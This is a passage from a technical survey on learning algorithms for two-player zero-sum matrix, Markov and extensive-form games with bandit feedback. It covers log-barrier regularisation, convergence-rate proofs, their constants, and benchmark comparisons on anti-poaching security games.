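At the regularised equilibrium, an action worse than the best one by Δ has a probability of roughly τ/Δ when τ is small. With an entropy penalty, the probability would be only about exp(−Δ/τ). Suppose again that the max-player has one action and the min-player has two, with losses of 0.4 and 0.5. With τ = 0.01, the min-player uses the worse action 9% of the time under the log-barrier and less than 0.005% of the time under entropy. The extra exploration adds about τ to a player's expected loss for each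 bad action. If the players have A and B actions, the regularised equilibrium has a gap of at most τ(A + B − 2) in the original game, compared with τ(ln A + ln B) for entropy.

The min-player starts with the uniform strategy. In round t it does the following, and the max-player does the same with one minus the loss.

1. It draws an action from xₜ and sees the realised loss.
2. It computes the plain importance-weighted estimate of every action's loss.
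3. It subtracts τₜ/xₜ(a) from the estimate for every action a, which makes rare actions look better.
4. It takes a mirror descent step of size ηₜ, using the Bregman divergence of the log-barrier instead of the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

Solving the minimisation in step 4 gives

1/xₜ₊₁(a) = (1 − ηₜτₜ)/xₜ(a) + ηₜ · (estimated loss of a) + λ

where λ is the same for all the player's actions and makes the probabilities sum to one. The estimate for the action played is its loss divided by xₜ(a), so a loss of 1 multiplies the reciprocal of the probability by about 1 + ηₜ, however rare the action is. With η = 0.1 and no penalty, one bad draw of a 1% action lowers its probability to about 0.91%. The same draw under exponential weights lowered it to less than one in two million.

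The step size and the penalty strength are

ηₜ = η₀ (t + T₀)^(-3/4)

τₜ = τ₀ ln((t + T₀)/δ) (t + T₀)^(-1/4)

where δ is the permitted failure probability and T₀ is an offset that makes the first steps smaller. The proof treats the two strategies as one long vector with a common step size. The players therefore have to start together and agree on the constants, which depend on the total number of actions.

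### Where the exponents come from

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the two exponents come from balancing two effects on the squared error. In each round, the penalty removes a fraction of about ητ of this error, and noise adds about η².

1. The two effects cancel when the squared error is about η²/(ητ) = η/τ.
2. The penalty itself costs about τ. For the remaining error to be no larger, η/τ must be about τ², so η is about τ³.
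3. The players can correct their early mistakes only if ητ is at least of order 1/t. A larger value would let in more noise than necessary, so ητ should be about 1/t.
4. Together these give τ⁴ = 1/t. The penalty is therefore t^(-1/4), the step size is t^(-3/4), and the gap is about t^(-1/4).

After a million rounds, τ is about 0.032 and η is about 0.00003. Step 3 also constrains the constants. If the squared error shrinks by a fraction c/t per round, early errors fall as t^(-c), so c must exceed 1/2 for them to fall faster than the target rate of t^(-1/2).

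In round T, these are of the same orders of magnitude as in Uncoupled Regularized EXP3 when it is tuned for T rounds, but here the penalty is right in every round. The hard part was proving that the players keep up as the penalty changes.

### Measuring losses instead of distance

Earlier proofs bounded the distance between the players and the regularised equilibrium. When ητ is of order 1/t, the regularised equilibrium can move too far for this distance to shrink at the required rate. The 2026 proof instead measures how far the players' regularised losses are from satisfying the equilibrium conditions.

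The earlier entropy example, with τ = t^(-1/4), shows the difference. When the losses of the min-player's two actions differ by 0.01, the regularised equilibrium moves by about four percentage points between rounds 100 million and 200 million. If the player started at the equilibrium and did not move with it, its two regularised losses would be equal at first and differ by only 0.0016 at round 200 million, when τ is 0.0084. If the actions' losses differed by 0.001, the equilibrium would move just as far between rounds one trillion and two trillion, but the regularised losses would differ by only 0.00016.

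Fiegel and colleagues first explain their method for ordinary gradient descent, where the penalty is half the squared length of the strategies. They ignore the requirement that probabilities be positive and sum to one, and assume the noise has bounded variance. Let w be the vector of both players' strategies, F(w) the vector of expected losses for all their actions, and R = F(w) + τw the regularised losses.

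1. On average, the players move by −ηR. Because the game is zero-sum, the resulting change in F(w) is at right angles to R, so to first order it turns R without changing its length. The penalty term shortens R. Together they reduce the squared length of R by a fraction of about 2ητ, which is 2/t with the chosen constants.
2. The noise adds a term of order η² = t^(-3/2).
3. As τ falls, R changes by the decrease in τ times w, which has order t^(-5/4). This adds at most |R|²/t to the squared length, plus another term of order t^(-3/2).
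4. The expected squared length in the next round is therefore at most (1 − 1/t)|R|² + C t^(-3/2) for some constant C. This recursion keeps it near or below 2C/√t, so R has a typical size of t^(-1/4).
5. F(w) differs from R only by τw, which is also of order t^(-1/4). Without constraints, F(w) is zero exactly at equilibrium.

The new measure helps in the third step, which depends only on how much τ changes and on the size of w, not on how far the regularised equilibrium moves.

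The sketch applies to noisy gradients, for which Kim and Alacaoglu proved the same anytime rate by a different method. The algorithm uses a log-barrier because the sketch does not cover importance-weighted estimates, whose variance is unbounded.

### Rare actions in the local norm

Mirror descent measures the size of a loss estimate with a local norm, which depends on the current strategy x and determines how much noise a step adds. Under entropy, the squared local norm of a vector of estimates g is the sum over actions a of x(a) g(a)². Under the log-barrier, it is the sum of x(a)² g(a)².

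Suppose a player draws an action with probability 0.001, and the action's loss is always 1. When the player draws it, the estimated loss is 1,000.

| How to measure the estimate | Squared size when the player draws the action | Average contribution per round |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary length | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Local norm of entropy | 1,000 | 1 |
| Local norm of the log-barrier | 1 | 0.001 |

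Entropy therefore keeps the noise small only on average, while the log-barrier keeps it small on every draw.

Fiegel and colleagues state that the combined norm of both players' estimates is at most 2. In fact it never exceeds 1, because the min-player contributes the square of the loss and the max-player contributes the square of one minus the loss.

The corresponding norm for changes in strategy measures each change relative to the current probability, so raising one action's probability from 0.1% to 0.11% counts as much as raising another's from 10% to 11%. In this norm, a change of size r in the strategies changes the losses by at most √K · r, where K is the total number of actions of both players. This bound replaces the ordinary smoothness assumption in the sketch.

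The norm changes as the players move, which complicates the proof. Fiegel and colleagues show that, if the step size is small enough, no probability more than doubles or falls by more than half in a single round, so the norm changes by only a small fraction per round. The proof must also account for the difference, of order η², between a mirror descent step and a straight gradient step. These corrections make the appendix long, and Fiegel and colleagues leave open whether a simpler proof exists.

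### From regularised losses to the gap

Because a player's probabilities must sum to one, her regularised losses at the regularised equilibrium only have to be equal, not necessarily zero, for no shift of probability to help. Let ℓ(a) be the expected loss of action a for the min-player, so its regularised loss is ℓ(a) − τ/x(a). The proof adds to these regularised losses the constant c that makes them smallest in the local norm, and does the same for the max-player. It measures progress by D, the combined size of both players' shifted losses.

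In the example with losses of 0.4 and 0.5 and τ = 0.01, suppose the min-player uses the worse action 5% of the time instead of 9%. Its regularised losses are about 0.39 for the better action and 0.30 for the worse one. These differ by 0.09, but D is only about 0.0045 because the local norm gives the rare action little weight.

If D is at most τ, the duality gap is at most 2τK. The argument takes three steps.

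1. No single term can exceed the whole, so x(a)(ℓ(a) + c) differs from τ by at most τ. It therefore lies between 0 and 2τ for every action.
2. Adding c to all losses does not change how much the player could gain by switching strategy. Since every ℓ(a) + c is now at least zero, the gain is at most the player's current average of these numbers.
3. That average is the sum of x(a)(ℓ(a) + c), which is at most 2τ times the number of the player's actions. Adding the two players' gains gives 2τK.

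The players do not have to be close to the regularised equilibrium in the ordinary sense for this to work.

### One bound for every round

The remaining task is to show that D stays below τₜ in every round. Let s = t + T₀ and U = D² / (τ₀² ln(s/δ)). As in the sketch, U shrinks by a fraction 1/s each round and gains at most (s + 1)^(-3/2). Noise also changes U by a random amount with mean zero and size at most (s + 1)^(-3/4) · √(U/2). This change gets smaller as U does, because the noise changes D² mainly in proportion to D.

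Fiegel and colleagues then consider the quantity

Q = exp(√s · U)/s

and show that it never rises on average from one round to the next. It starts at 1 or below. Ville's inequality states that such a quantity ever exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. In the same way, a gambler who starts with one coin and plays fair games without borrowing has at most a 5% chance of ever having more than 20. The inequality covers the whole game at once, so the proof does not need to divide δ among the rounds.

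If Q stays at or below 1/δ, then U is at most ln(s/δ)/√s, and multiplying out gives D ≤ τₜ. Some of the estimates hold only while D is below this limit, so the proof follows the players up to the first violation and shows that there is probably never one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is therefore at most

2Kτ₀ ln((t + T₀)/δ) (t + T₀)^(-1/4)

in every round t. The same bound extends to games with several moves.

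### Constants and the number of actions

The theorem does not give values for η₀ and τ₀. It requires η₀ and 1/(η₀τ₀) to be "o(1)", which here means below a threshold that depends on K and δ, so the offset τ₀ must be large. It also requires η₀τ₀ ≤ T₀/(ln T₀)⁴ and T₀ ≤ τ₀⁴ ln²(1/δ). Fiegel and colleagues did not compute the constants. They expect them to be high in theory but conjecture that they would be "reasonable in practice".

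In September 2026, Zhang worked out a set of values that meets the conditions. For δ below about 0.135, with M a large constant and Λ = ln(MK/δ), they are

η₀ = 1/(MΛ²), τ₀ = M²KΛ², T₀ = τ₀⁴ (rounded up)

The bound has two factors of K. One comes from converting D into a gap. The other comes from the falling penalty, whose effect the players can absorb only if η₀τ₀ is large compared with K. Since η₀ must stay small, τ₀ must grow in proportion to K. With d actions per player, K is 2d, so the bound grows as d², up to logarithms.

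Zhang's calculation also restores factors of 2 that the original appendix drops in two places. It accounts for them by keeping D below τₜ/4 instead of τₜ, and the rate does not change.

Zhang's proof works for M = 1,024 or more. With M = 1,024, two actions per player and δ = 0.05, τ₀ is about 500 million and T₀ is about 8 × 10³⁴. The bound on the gap falls below 1 only after about 5 × 10⁴⁶ rounds. The first step size is about 5 × 10⁻³², so the players would still choose their actions almost exactly uniformly after a trillion rounds. Zhang chose these values to find the dependence on d, and smaller ones may also satisfy the conditions. But anyone who wants to run the algorithm has to use constants outside the range the proof covers.

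Much smaller constants seem to work in simple cases. With η₀ and τ₀ set to 1 and the offset and logarithm left out, a rough calculation for matching pennies, with losses rescaled to 0 and 1, gives an average gap of about 0.23 t^(-1/4), or 0.007 after a million rounds. This game is favourable because its equilibrium is already uniform, so the penalty does not move it. In the game with losses of 0.4 and 0.5, the same penalty makes the regularised equilibrium use the worse action 22% of the time, which gives a gap of 0.022.

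The logarithm in the penalty has a larger effect than the notation suggests. With δ = 0.05, it raises τ in round one million from 0.032 to 0.53, a factor of about 17. The regularised equilibrium then uses the worse action 48% of the time, nearly as often as random choice would.

The players also have to choose δ in advance, and the theorem does not guarantee that they recover if the bound ever fails.

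### Tests and open questions

The 2026 paper by Fiegel and colleagues contains no experiments, but Hait and colleagues included the algorithm in a comparison the following month. They used two security games in which a mobile defender protects targets on a 7 × 7 grid, with payoff matrices of size 61 × 21 and 39 × 35. They ran each algorithm ten times on each game, for 10 million rounds per run. They used the parameter values that theory specified and tuned the rest for stable performance.

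The measured exponent roughly matched the predicted one for most of the six algorithms. The algorithm by Hait and colleagues, which also uses the opponent's actions, had the smallest gap throughout.

These games are too large for the log-barrier theorem to explain the results. In the first game K is 82, so even ignoring constants and logarithms, K² t^(-1/4) is about 120 after 10 million rounds, whereas the gap cannot exceed 2 when losses lie between −1 and 1. The older bound of (d/t)^(1/5) from Cai and colleagues, with d = 61 and the same terms ignored, gives about 0.09. The experiment therefore tests how the algorithm behaves with tuned constants, and cannot confirm or rule out the d² dependence.

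It is also unclear whether the log-barrier is necessary. Fiegel and colleagues ask whether another penalty, such as entropy, could shrink during play and still give an anytime guarantee, perhaps only in expectation. The new measure of progress avoids the obstacle that stopped their 2025 attempt with entropy. But with entropy, a single bad draw can change a rare action's probability by a huge factor, and the new proof relies on such changes being small. They also ask whether an optimistic version, which uses the last loss estimate to predict the next, would converge and perform better in practice.

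## What changes when the opponent's actions are seen

When both players see each other's actions, their current strategies can approach equilibrium as fast as their average strategies. They still get only one noisy loss per round, and last-iterate convergence still requires them to stay close to equilibrium in every round, so the slower rates under bandit feedback come from not seeing the opponent's actions. The table gives the best exponents, ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of actions.

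| What must be small | Actions hidden | Actions seen |
|---|---|---|
| Gap of the average strategies | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Mean of the gaps in all rounds so far | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Gap in all rounds at once, with high probability | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Players in several settings can see their opponent's actions. Sellers can watch a competitor's prices, bidders in an advertising auction may learn the winning bid, and in self-play one program can record both players' actions. In preference learning, a program picks two options and a user says which is better, so the matrix entry behind each answer is also known.

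### A shared estimate of the matrix

Both players know which matrix entry produced each loss, so each can estimate an entry by averaging the losses observed there. Their records are the same, so their estimates are too. Each can then solve the estimated game alone and reach the same pair of strategies, without a shared random seed or any messages. Hait and colleagues note that whether such players count as uncoupled depends on the definition, since Fiegel and colleagues' definition excludes them.

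The players still have to collect the readings. They visit the entry for row a and column b with probability x(a)y(b), so near an equilibrium that leaves some actions out, they learn little about those actions. One remedy is for each player to solve the estimated game and then mix in the uniform strategy with weight α. If row a and column b are both rare, the players visit their entry only when both explore at once, in a fraction α²/d² of rounds. After t rounds the estimate of that entry has an error of about d/(α√t), while mixing increases a player's loss by about α. The two are equal when α is √d · t^(-1/4). With ten actions each and a million rounds, α is 0.1 and the players have visited the rarest entries about 100 times.

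Hait and colleagues prove that the gap under this scheme is of order √d · t^(-1/4) with high probability. The exponent is no better than the one players can reach without seeing any actions.

### Why elimination fails

In a one-player bandit problem, uniform exploration is also too slow, but elimination works, where the player drops every action that the data show cannot be the best and plays the others about equally often. Liu, Wang and colleagues proved in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that, with high probability, standard elimination algorithms with d actions stay within about √(d/t) of the best action in every round t at once. They had applications such as clinical trials in mind, where a late return to a bad treatment would harm a patient even if the average result were good. Optimistic algorithms, which favour actions that might still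 turn out to be good, cannot match this guarantee because they occasionally return to bad actions.

Elimination works because playing an action also tests it. In a game, however, the gap of a pair of actions depends on the other entries in the same row and column, so playing the pair does not reveal its gap. Hait and colleagues illustrate this with a three-by-three game in which ε is small, positive and unknown. Each cell gives the min-player's mean loss, followed by the duality gap if both players always used that row and column.

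| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 (gap 0) | −1 (gap 1) | 0 (gap ε) |
| Row 2 | 1 (gap 1) | 0 (gap 2) | −ε (gap 1 + ε) |
| Row 3 | 0 (gap ε) | ε (gap 1 + ε) | 0 (gap 2ε) |

Every pair that involves row 2 or column 2 has a gap of at least 1, so an elimination method would soon drop all five. The four remaining pairs have a mean loss of zero whatever ε is, so from then on the players learn nothing about ε and cannot tell whether row 3 with column 3 is at equilibrium or 2ε away from it. To find out, they would have to play row 2 against column 3 or row 3 against column 2, both of which are far from equilibrium.

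The game itself is not hard. Row 1 never gives the min-player a larger loss than row 3, so a player who always used row 1 would be at equilibrium. The example only rules out methods that rank pairs by their gaps while avoiding bad pairs. Aadirupa Saha and Akshay Krishnamurthy had used it in 2022 to show that an algorithm that estimates every pair's gap to within a constant factor, up to a small error, cannot keep its regret to order √t. Elimination has a further problem in games without a pure equilibrium, where the players are looking for a pair of probability distributions and have no finite list to shorten.

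### Solving an estimated game with a log-barrier

PMO-LB, the algorithm by Hait and colleagues, never drops an action. It divides play into epochs of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, and the players' strategies stay fixed within each epoch. At the start of epoch s, each player does the following.

1. It averages the losses from the previous epoch for each entry of the matrix, which gives an estimate Ĝ. Entries that the players did not visit get the value zero.
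2. It finds the equilibrium (x, y) of the game with expected loss xᵀĜy + τΨ(x) − τΨ(y), where Ψ is the log-barrier.
3. It plays its own half of that equilibrium until the epoch ends.

The penalty strength τ is 128 d · 2^(-s/2) · √ln(8d²s²/δ), so it falls roughly as t^(-1/2). The players need a common clock and must agree on δ. After a million rounds they are in epoch 20 and have changed their strategies only 19 times.

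The proof starts from a property of the log-barrier. If the players switched to row a and column b, their combined gain in the estimated game, before counting the penalty, would be at most

2dτ − τ/x(a) − τ/y(b)

Switching to a rare action therefore looks unprofitable, by a margin that grows as the action becomes rarer. The players' estimates are also less accurate for rare actions, but the error grows only as 1/√x(a), while the margin grows as 1/x(a). If an action's probability falls from 10% to 0.1%, the error grows tenfold and the margin a hundredfold. The margin can therefore offset the error for every action, up to a remainder of order dτ.

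The argument also requires that no action's probability rise too much between epochs, because the estimates come from the previous epoch and their accuracy depends on the probabilities the players used then. Hait and colleagues prove that no action becomes more than 16d times as likely from one epoch to the next. Uniform exploration doesn't guarantee this, because a small change in the estimates can make the players jump to a row that they have hardly tried. By a rough calculation, uniform exploration would reach t^(-1/3) if its strategies were equally stable. The log-barrier does better than that because it explores promising actions more often than bad ones.

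With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap in every round t is at most of order

d² · √( ln(d ln t/δ)/t )

With two actions per player, losses between −1 and 1 and δ = 0.05, the explicit bound in the proof falls below 1 after about 17 million rounds. For the log-barrier algorithm with hidden actions, the corresponding number of rounds, using Zhang's constants, was about 5 × 10⁴⁶. Hait and colleagues suspect that the factor d² is larger than necessary.

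PMO-LB converges but is not rational in the sense defined earlier. Like Minimax-Q, it keeps playing close to equilibrium even against a weak opponent, because the opponent's habits don't affect the matrix it estimates.

### Tests on security games

The two security games in the earlier comparison come from *GUARD* (Krever, Černý and colleagues, 2025), a collection of benchmarks built from public data. In its anti-poaching games, rangers patrol a grid that represents a national park, and poachers choose which targets to attack. The value of a target depends on how often tracked animals visit the area. One of the data sets comes from six elephants that wore GPS collars in Lobéké National Park in Cameroon between 2002 and 2007.

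In both test games the defender patrols for five time steps, and the target values are based on six clusters of animal sightings. The game with the 61 × 21 matrix has five stationary attackers, and the other has four. Hait and colleagues compared these six algorithms.

| Algorithm | Uses the opponent's actions | Predicted exponent |
|---|---|---|
| PMO-LB | Yes | 1/2 |
| Uniform exploration | Yes | 1/4 |
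| Cai and colleagues, 2023 | No | 1/8 |
| Cai and colleagues, 2025 | No | 1/5 |
| Fiegel and colleagues, 2025 | No | 1/3 or 1/4, depending on the measure |
| Fiegel and colleagues, 2026 | No | 1/4 |

PMO-LB had the smallest gap throughout. The comparison with uniform exploration is the most informative about the algorithm because both methods had the same information.

The theorem's constants cannot explain these results. With 61 actions and δ = 0.05, the prescribed τ would still be about 8 after 10 million rounds, so the players would choose almost uniformly. The runs presumably used a much smaller constant. The games may also be easier than most. Krever and colleagues found that several standard equilibrium-finding algorithms converged faster on GUARD's realistic games than on randomised versions of them.

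### The best dependence on the number of actions

In September 2026, Zhang reduced the factor d² to √d. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap in every round t is at most of order

√(d/t) · (ln(dt/δ))^(3/2)

With ten actions per player, and ignoring logarithms and constants, this bound is about 32 times smaller than that of Hait and colleagues, so the players need a thousandth as many rounds to guarantee the same gap. The bound is the best possible apart from logarithms, because when all the columns are identical, the game is a bandit problem with d actions, and seeing the opponent's choice of column gives the min-player no useful information.

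Zhang builds on the averaging reduction of Cai and colleagues, in which each player's private learner needs its losses against the other private learner, not against the strategy the opponent is playing. Players who can't see each other's actions recover these losses by a subtraction that magnifies errors, but players who can see them can reweight each loss instead. Suppose the max-player shows heads half the time, but its private learner would show heads 80% of the time. The min-player then multiplies losses against heads by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and losses against tails by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. It can do this because both players can compute the strategies in play and those of the private learners from their common record.

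These weights can become very large when a learner favours an action that its player rarely uses. Zhang limits the resulting noise in two ways:

- **Adaptive averaging:** both players give the round's private strategies a weight of d divided by the sum of all such probability ratios, up to a maximum of 1. With two actions each, the weight is 1/2 when the private strategies match those in play. If one player uses an action 1% of the time and its learner would use it 50% of the time, the weight drops to about 0.04.
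- **Ratio correction:** after each exponential weights update, a learner multiplies each action's probability by the old probability in play divided by the new one, and then rescales. This pulls it back from actions it favours much more than its player does. In the regret bound, the correction contributes a negative term that cancels the noise.

To keep the gap small throughout, the players work in phases. Each phase starts from a baseline pair of strategies with a gap of at most e, and the players gradually mix in their learners' strategies. The phase ends when those strategies have three times the weight of the baseline. The gap never exceeds 5e/4 during the phase and is at most 5e/16 at the end, so the next phase can start with a bound of e/2. Each halving takes about four times as many rounds as the one before, which gives the exponent 1/2.

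The method needs no shared seed or horizon, and each round takes computing time proportional to d. Zhang reports no experiments, and the constants are still large. With ten actions per player and δ = 0.05, the proof guarantees a gap below 1 only after between 24 million and 550 million rounds. The bound by Hait and colleagues guarantees this only after about nine billion.

### Opponents who do not follow the algorithm

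All these convergence rates assume that both players use the same method. A second paper from the same month, *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026), considers one learner facing an arbitrary opponent, who may know the matrix and the learner's current mixed strategy. It measures Nash regret, which is the learner's expected total loss minus the value of the game times the number of rounds.

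If the learner cannot see the opponent's actions, no algorithm can guarantee Nash regret below order √T, even when the matrix comes from a fixed, finite list of two-by-two games. Zhang attributes this bound to Ito and colleagues. A learner who sees the actions can keep Nash regret to C ln²T in every matrix game, where C depends on the matrix. After a million rounds, ln²T is about 190 and √T is 1,000. But C can be arbitrarily large, because one-player bandit problems are a special case and their worst-case regret is of order √T.

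Here too, seeing the actions helps only if the learner uses them well. A learner that just plays an equilibrium of its estimated matrix can have Nash regret of order √T even in a fixed two-by-two game. Zhang's learner also watches for imbalances in the opponent's choice of columns and shifts its own strategy to exploit them, which offsets the regret caused by its estimation errors. The opponent can keep the learner from seeing some entries by never playing their columns, so the learner assumes that each entry is as favourable to it as possible until it has seen that entry a set number of times. If this assumption is wrong, it adds no regret unless the opponent plays the column, in which case the learner soon gets the observations it needs to correct it.

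## Games with states or several moves

Results from 2026 show that players who see only their own losses can also approach equilibrium at a rate of t^(-1/4) in two wider classes of games, Markov games and extensive-form games. In a Markov game, the players' actions affect which matrix game they face next. In an extensive-form game, they make several moves before a round ends. The Markov result requires every state to keep recurring, and without that assumption the known guarantee is slower and weaker.

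### Markov games

A Markov game, or stochastic game, has a finite set of states, each with its own loss matrix. In each round both players see the current state, choose actions and see the realised loss. The next state is random, with probabilities that depend on the current state and both actions. A loss k rounds ahead is weighted by ρᵏ, where the discount factor ρ is below 1.

A policy consists of a mixed strategy for every state. The duality gap is a difference in total discounted losses, measured from the starting state where that difference is largest. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor ρ is 0.9, the gap can be as large as 10.

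Each state has a local matrix game, whose entries are the immediate loss plus ρ times the expected value of the next state. If the players knew the equilibrium values, they could solve the local games one by one. They don't, so they have to estimate the values as they play, and every change in the estimates changes the local games.

In 2023, Cai and colleagues ran a copy of their entropy-regularised matrix-game algorithm in each state. Each player adds ρ times the estimated value of the next state to the loss it sees, then moves its estimate for the current state a fraction κ of the way towards that total. Both players see the same losses and states, so their value estimates agree without communication.

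The proof assumes that under every pair of fixed policies, the expected time to get from any state to any other is at most L, which the players don't need to know. With high probability, the gap in every round t is then of order t^(-1/(9+ν)), for any positive ν chosen in advance.

### How changing values slow the players down

In a Markov game, the regularised equilibrium moves as the penalty τ weakens and as the value estimates change the local losses. A weak penalty makes the equilibrium sensitive to these losses, and a change of size κ in them can move it by about κ/τ.

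1. The players close a fraction ητ of the divergence from the regularised equilibrium at each visit, where η is the step size. The movement therefore builds up a divergence of about κ/(ητ²).
2. For the resulting error to be no larger than the penalty's, this must be at most τ². So κ can be at most ητ⁴.
3. With τ = t^(-a), the matrix-game conditions already require η to be at most t^(-5a), which makes κ at most t^(-9a).
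4. If κ were 1/t, a could be 1/9. In the matrix game the limit was 1/8.

But κ has to fall a little more slowly than 1/t, because each value estimate depends on other estimates and early errors feed back into later ones. In a game with one state, a step of 1/t would reduce an early error only as t^(-(1−ρ)), which is t^(-0.1) for ρ = 0.9 and t^(-0.01) for ρ = 0.99.

This is why the exponent contains ν. The bound also has a factor of L^(2+1/ν), which grows rapidly as ν shrinks. For L = 10, choosing ν = 1 gives an exponent of 1/10 and a factor of 1,000, while ν = 0.1 gives an exponent of 1/9.1 and a factor of a trillion.

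### Path convergence

Some Markov games have states that are exponentially hard to reach whatever the players do, so the players cannot learn good strategies for every state. For games without the assumption on travel times, Cai and colleagues therefore define a weaker notion, path convergence. Let sₜ be the state in round t, and let Q*(s) be the local loss matrix at s computed with the equilibrium values. Path convergence means that

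(1/T) · sum over t of [ max over y′ of xₜ(sₜ)ᵀQ*(sₜ)y′ − min over x′ of x′ᵀQ*(sₜ)yₜ(sₜ) ]

goes to zero as T grows. Each term is the gap of the current strategies in the current state, on the assumption that both players will follow equilibrium policies from the next round on.

The algorithm adds a bonus that encourages players to visit rarely visited states. The number of rounds with a term above a threshold u is at most of order u^(-9), so the average term over T rounds is at most about u + u^(-9)/T. Setting u = T^(-1/10) gives a rate of t^(-1/10). The constants are enormous. With two states, two actions per player, ρ = 0.9, u = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound on the number of rounds with a term above u exceeds the total number of rounds played until that total passes 10⁶⁰, even if the unstated constant is 1.

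Path convergence implies that, in all but a vanishing share of rounds, the players' strategies are close to equilibrium by this measure. But it allows occasional bad rounds, and it does not limit how much an opponent could gain by deviating for several rounds in a row. Suppose the max-player can wait outside a room, with no gain or loss to either player, or pay 0.1 to enter and play matching pennies there forever. At equilibrium, playing in the room has value zero, so the max-player stays outside. If the min-player's policy is always to show heads in the room, every term in the path measure is still zero. Yet with ρ = 0.9, a max-player who entered and always showed tails would gain 8.9.

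### Smoothed best responses

Another family of algorithms uses best responses instead of mirror descent. In Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, each player keeps an estimate q(a) of the payoff of every action and updates at two speeds:

- **Estimates:** after playing action a and receiving payoff r, the player moves q(a) towards r by a fraction α. It leaves the other estimates alone and uses no importance weights.
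- **Strategy:** the player moves its mixed strategy by a smaller fraction β towards a smoothed best response, which gives each action a probability proportional to exp(q(a)/τ).

The strategy has to change more slowly so that the opponent's estimates can keep up with it. In the 2023 paper, β is a fixed multiple of α, and Chen and colleagues describe this as a single time scale.

For matrix games they prove that the expected gap after t rounds is at most of order 1/t plus a bias of 2τ ln d, where d is the larger number of actions. This does not contradict the lower bounds for bandit feedback, because the bias remains however long the players continue. Lowering τ reduces the bias but also reduces exploration. With two actions and τ = 0.1, the bias is 0.14 and each action is guaranteed a probability of only about two in a billion, so the number of rounds needed for a small gap can grow exponentially.

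Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, fix this by mixing the smoothed best response with the uniform strategy, which gets weight τ. For a matrix game, their bound on the expected gap has three main terms once the players have had about 1/β rounds to adjust, leaving out logarithms and factors that depend on d:

τ + √α/τ^(3/2) + β/(ατ²)

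To reduce the gap to ε, the players set τ to about ε, α to about ε⁵ and β to about ε⁸. They need about ε^(-8) rounds, a rate of t^(-1/8) in expectation. For ε = 0.1, the strategies move about a thousand times more slowly than the estimates. With two actions per player, the explicit bound falls below 1 only after roughly 10¹⁹ rounds.

In a Markov game, the players hold their value estimates fixed while they learn the local games in a long inner loop, then update the values. Each player computes values from its own payoff estimates, so the two sets of values need not be exact opposites and the local games are no longer exactly zero-sum. In the 2023 paper, this contributes to a slower rate of t^(-1/2), again with a bias that does not vanish. The 2024 paper removes the bias and reaches t^(-1/8), as in matrix games. The players need only about log(1/ε) value updates, because each one shrinks the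 old error by a constant factor.

The 2024 paper bounds the expected gap of the policies at the end of a run, but not the gap in every round. Its guarantee assumes step sizes tuned to the target accuracy and starting states drawn from a fixed distribution. It also requires the states to keep recurring, without a fixed period, under every pair of policies that never randomise, whereas the 2023 paper needs this to hold for only one pair of policies.

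### Reaching the matrix-game rate

In October 2026, *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* matched the convergence rate for matrix games, under the same assumption on travel times as Cai and colleagues. In the 2023 algorithm, the same value estimates average out noise and define the local games. Averaging works better when the estimates can change quickly, but the strategies need the local games to remain stable. The new algorithm, ARTD, separates the two tasks.

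1. The players keep the value estimates fixed until they have visited every state at least once. They update a state's strategy at each visit, using a log-barrier penalty of strength τ.
2. Meanwhile, they keep a separate, faster-moving average of the observed losses plus discounted values.
3. Once they have visited every state, they move each value estimate towards this average by at most βτ, where β is of order τ⁴ when τ is small.
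4. They then reduce τ by at most a fraction of order β. If the value estimates are far from the averages, they reduce it less.

After n such sweeps through the states, τ is about n^(-1/4), and a sweep takes about L + 1 rounds. With high probability, the gap in every round t is at most of order

(A + B) · (L + 1)^(1/4) · (1 − ρ)^(-9/4) · t^(-1/4)

for A and B actions, up to logarithmic factors. With two actions each, L = 10 and ρ = 0.9, this expression falls below the largest possible gap of 10 after about 280 million rounds. The proof also relies on an unspecified small constant in the step sizes, so the actual guarantee takes longer to become useful.

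The paper also proves that a player using ARTD approaches best-response performance against any opponent whose policy converges. The one-action argument for rationality does not cover this case.

| Work | Guarantee for Markov games | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, 2021 | End of a tuned run, high probability | t^(-1/8) |
| Cai and colleagues, 2023 | All rounds, high probability | t^(-1/(9+ν)) |
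| Chen and colleagues, 2024 | End of a tuned run, in expectation | t^(-1/8) |
| ARTD, 2026 | All rounds, high probability | t^(-1/4) |
| Cai and colleagues, 2023, any Markov game | Path convergence | t^(-1/10) |

### Which lower bounds carry over

A matrix game is a Markov game with one state, so the lower bounds that Fiegel and colleagues proved using two-by-two games also apply to Markov games. For a guarantee that covers all rounds at once, the lower bound is t^(-1/4). ARTD matches this rate when states keep recurring, so the exponent in the lower bound cannot be strengthened for those games. For the expected gap, no lower bound stronger than t^(-1/3) seems to be known for Markov games.

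The dependence on L also seems to be the best possible. Suppose L + 1 states repeat in a fixed cycle and only one of them contains a game from that family. After t rounds the players have played that game only about t/(L + 1) times, so the limit becomes ((L + 1)/t)^(1/4), up to a constant.

Much less is known about path convergence. In a one-state game, the path measure is the mean of the gaps so far, and this mean cannot shrink faster than t^(-1/3). The best known rate for path convergence is t^(-1/10).

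### Extensive-form games

An extensive-form game is a tree of successive moves, as in a hand of poker. At each move a player sees an information set, which contains all the positions the player cannot tell apart. One round of learning is one complete play of the game, and the players see only their own information sets, actions and losses. The theory assumes perfect recall, meaning players remember everything they have seen and done.

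A matrix with a row for every complete plan would be far too large. A player who makes ten moves with two actions each, and receives one of two signals between moves, has 349,525 information sets and therefore 2^349,525 plans.

The usual remedy is the sequence form, which gives each action a weight equal to the product of the player's own probabilities on the path up to and including it. If a player makes its first move with probability 0.5 and the next with probability 0.2, the second move has weight 0.1. The expected loss is linear in each player's weights, but not in the separate probabilities, because those multiply.

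Fiegel and colleagues extended their 2026 log-barrier algorithm to these weights. The penalty, which they call a dilated version of the log-barrier, is

−τ · (sum over information sets and actions of the logarithm of the weight)

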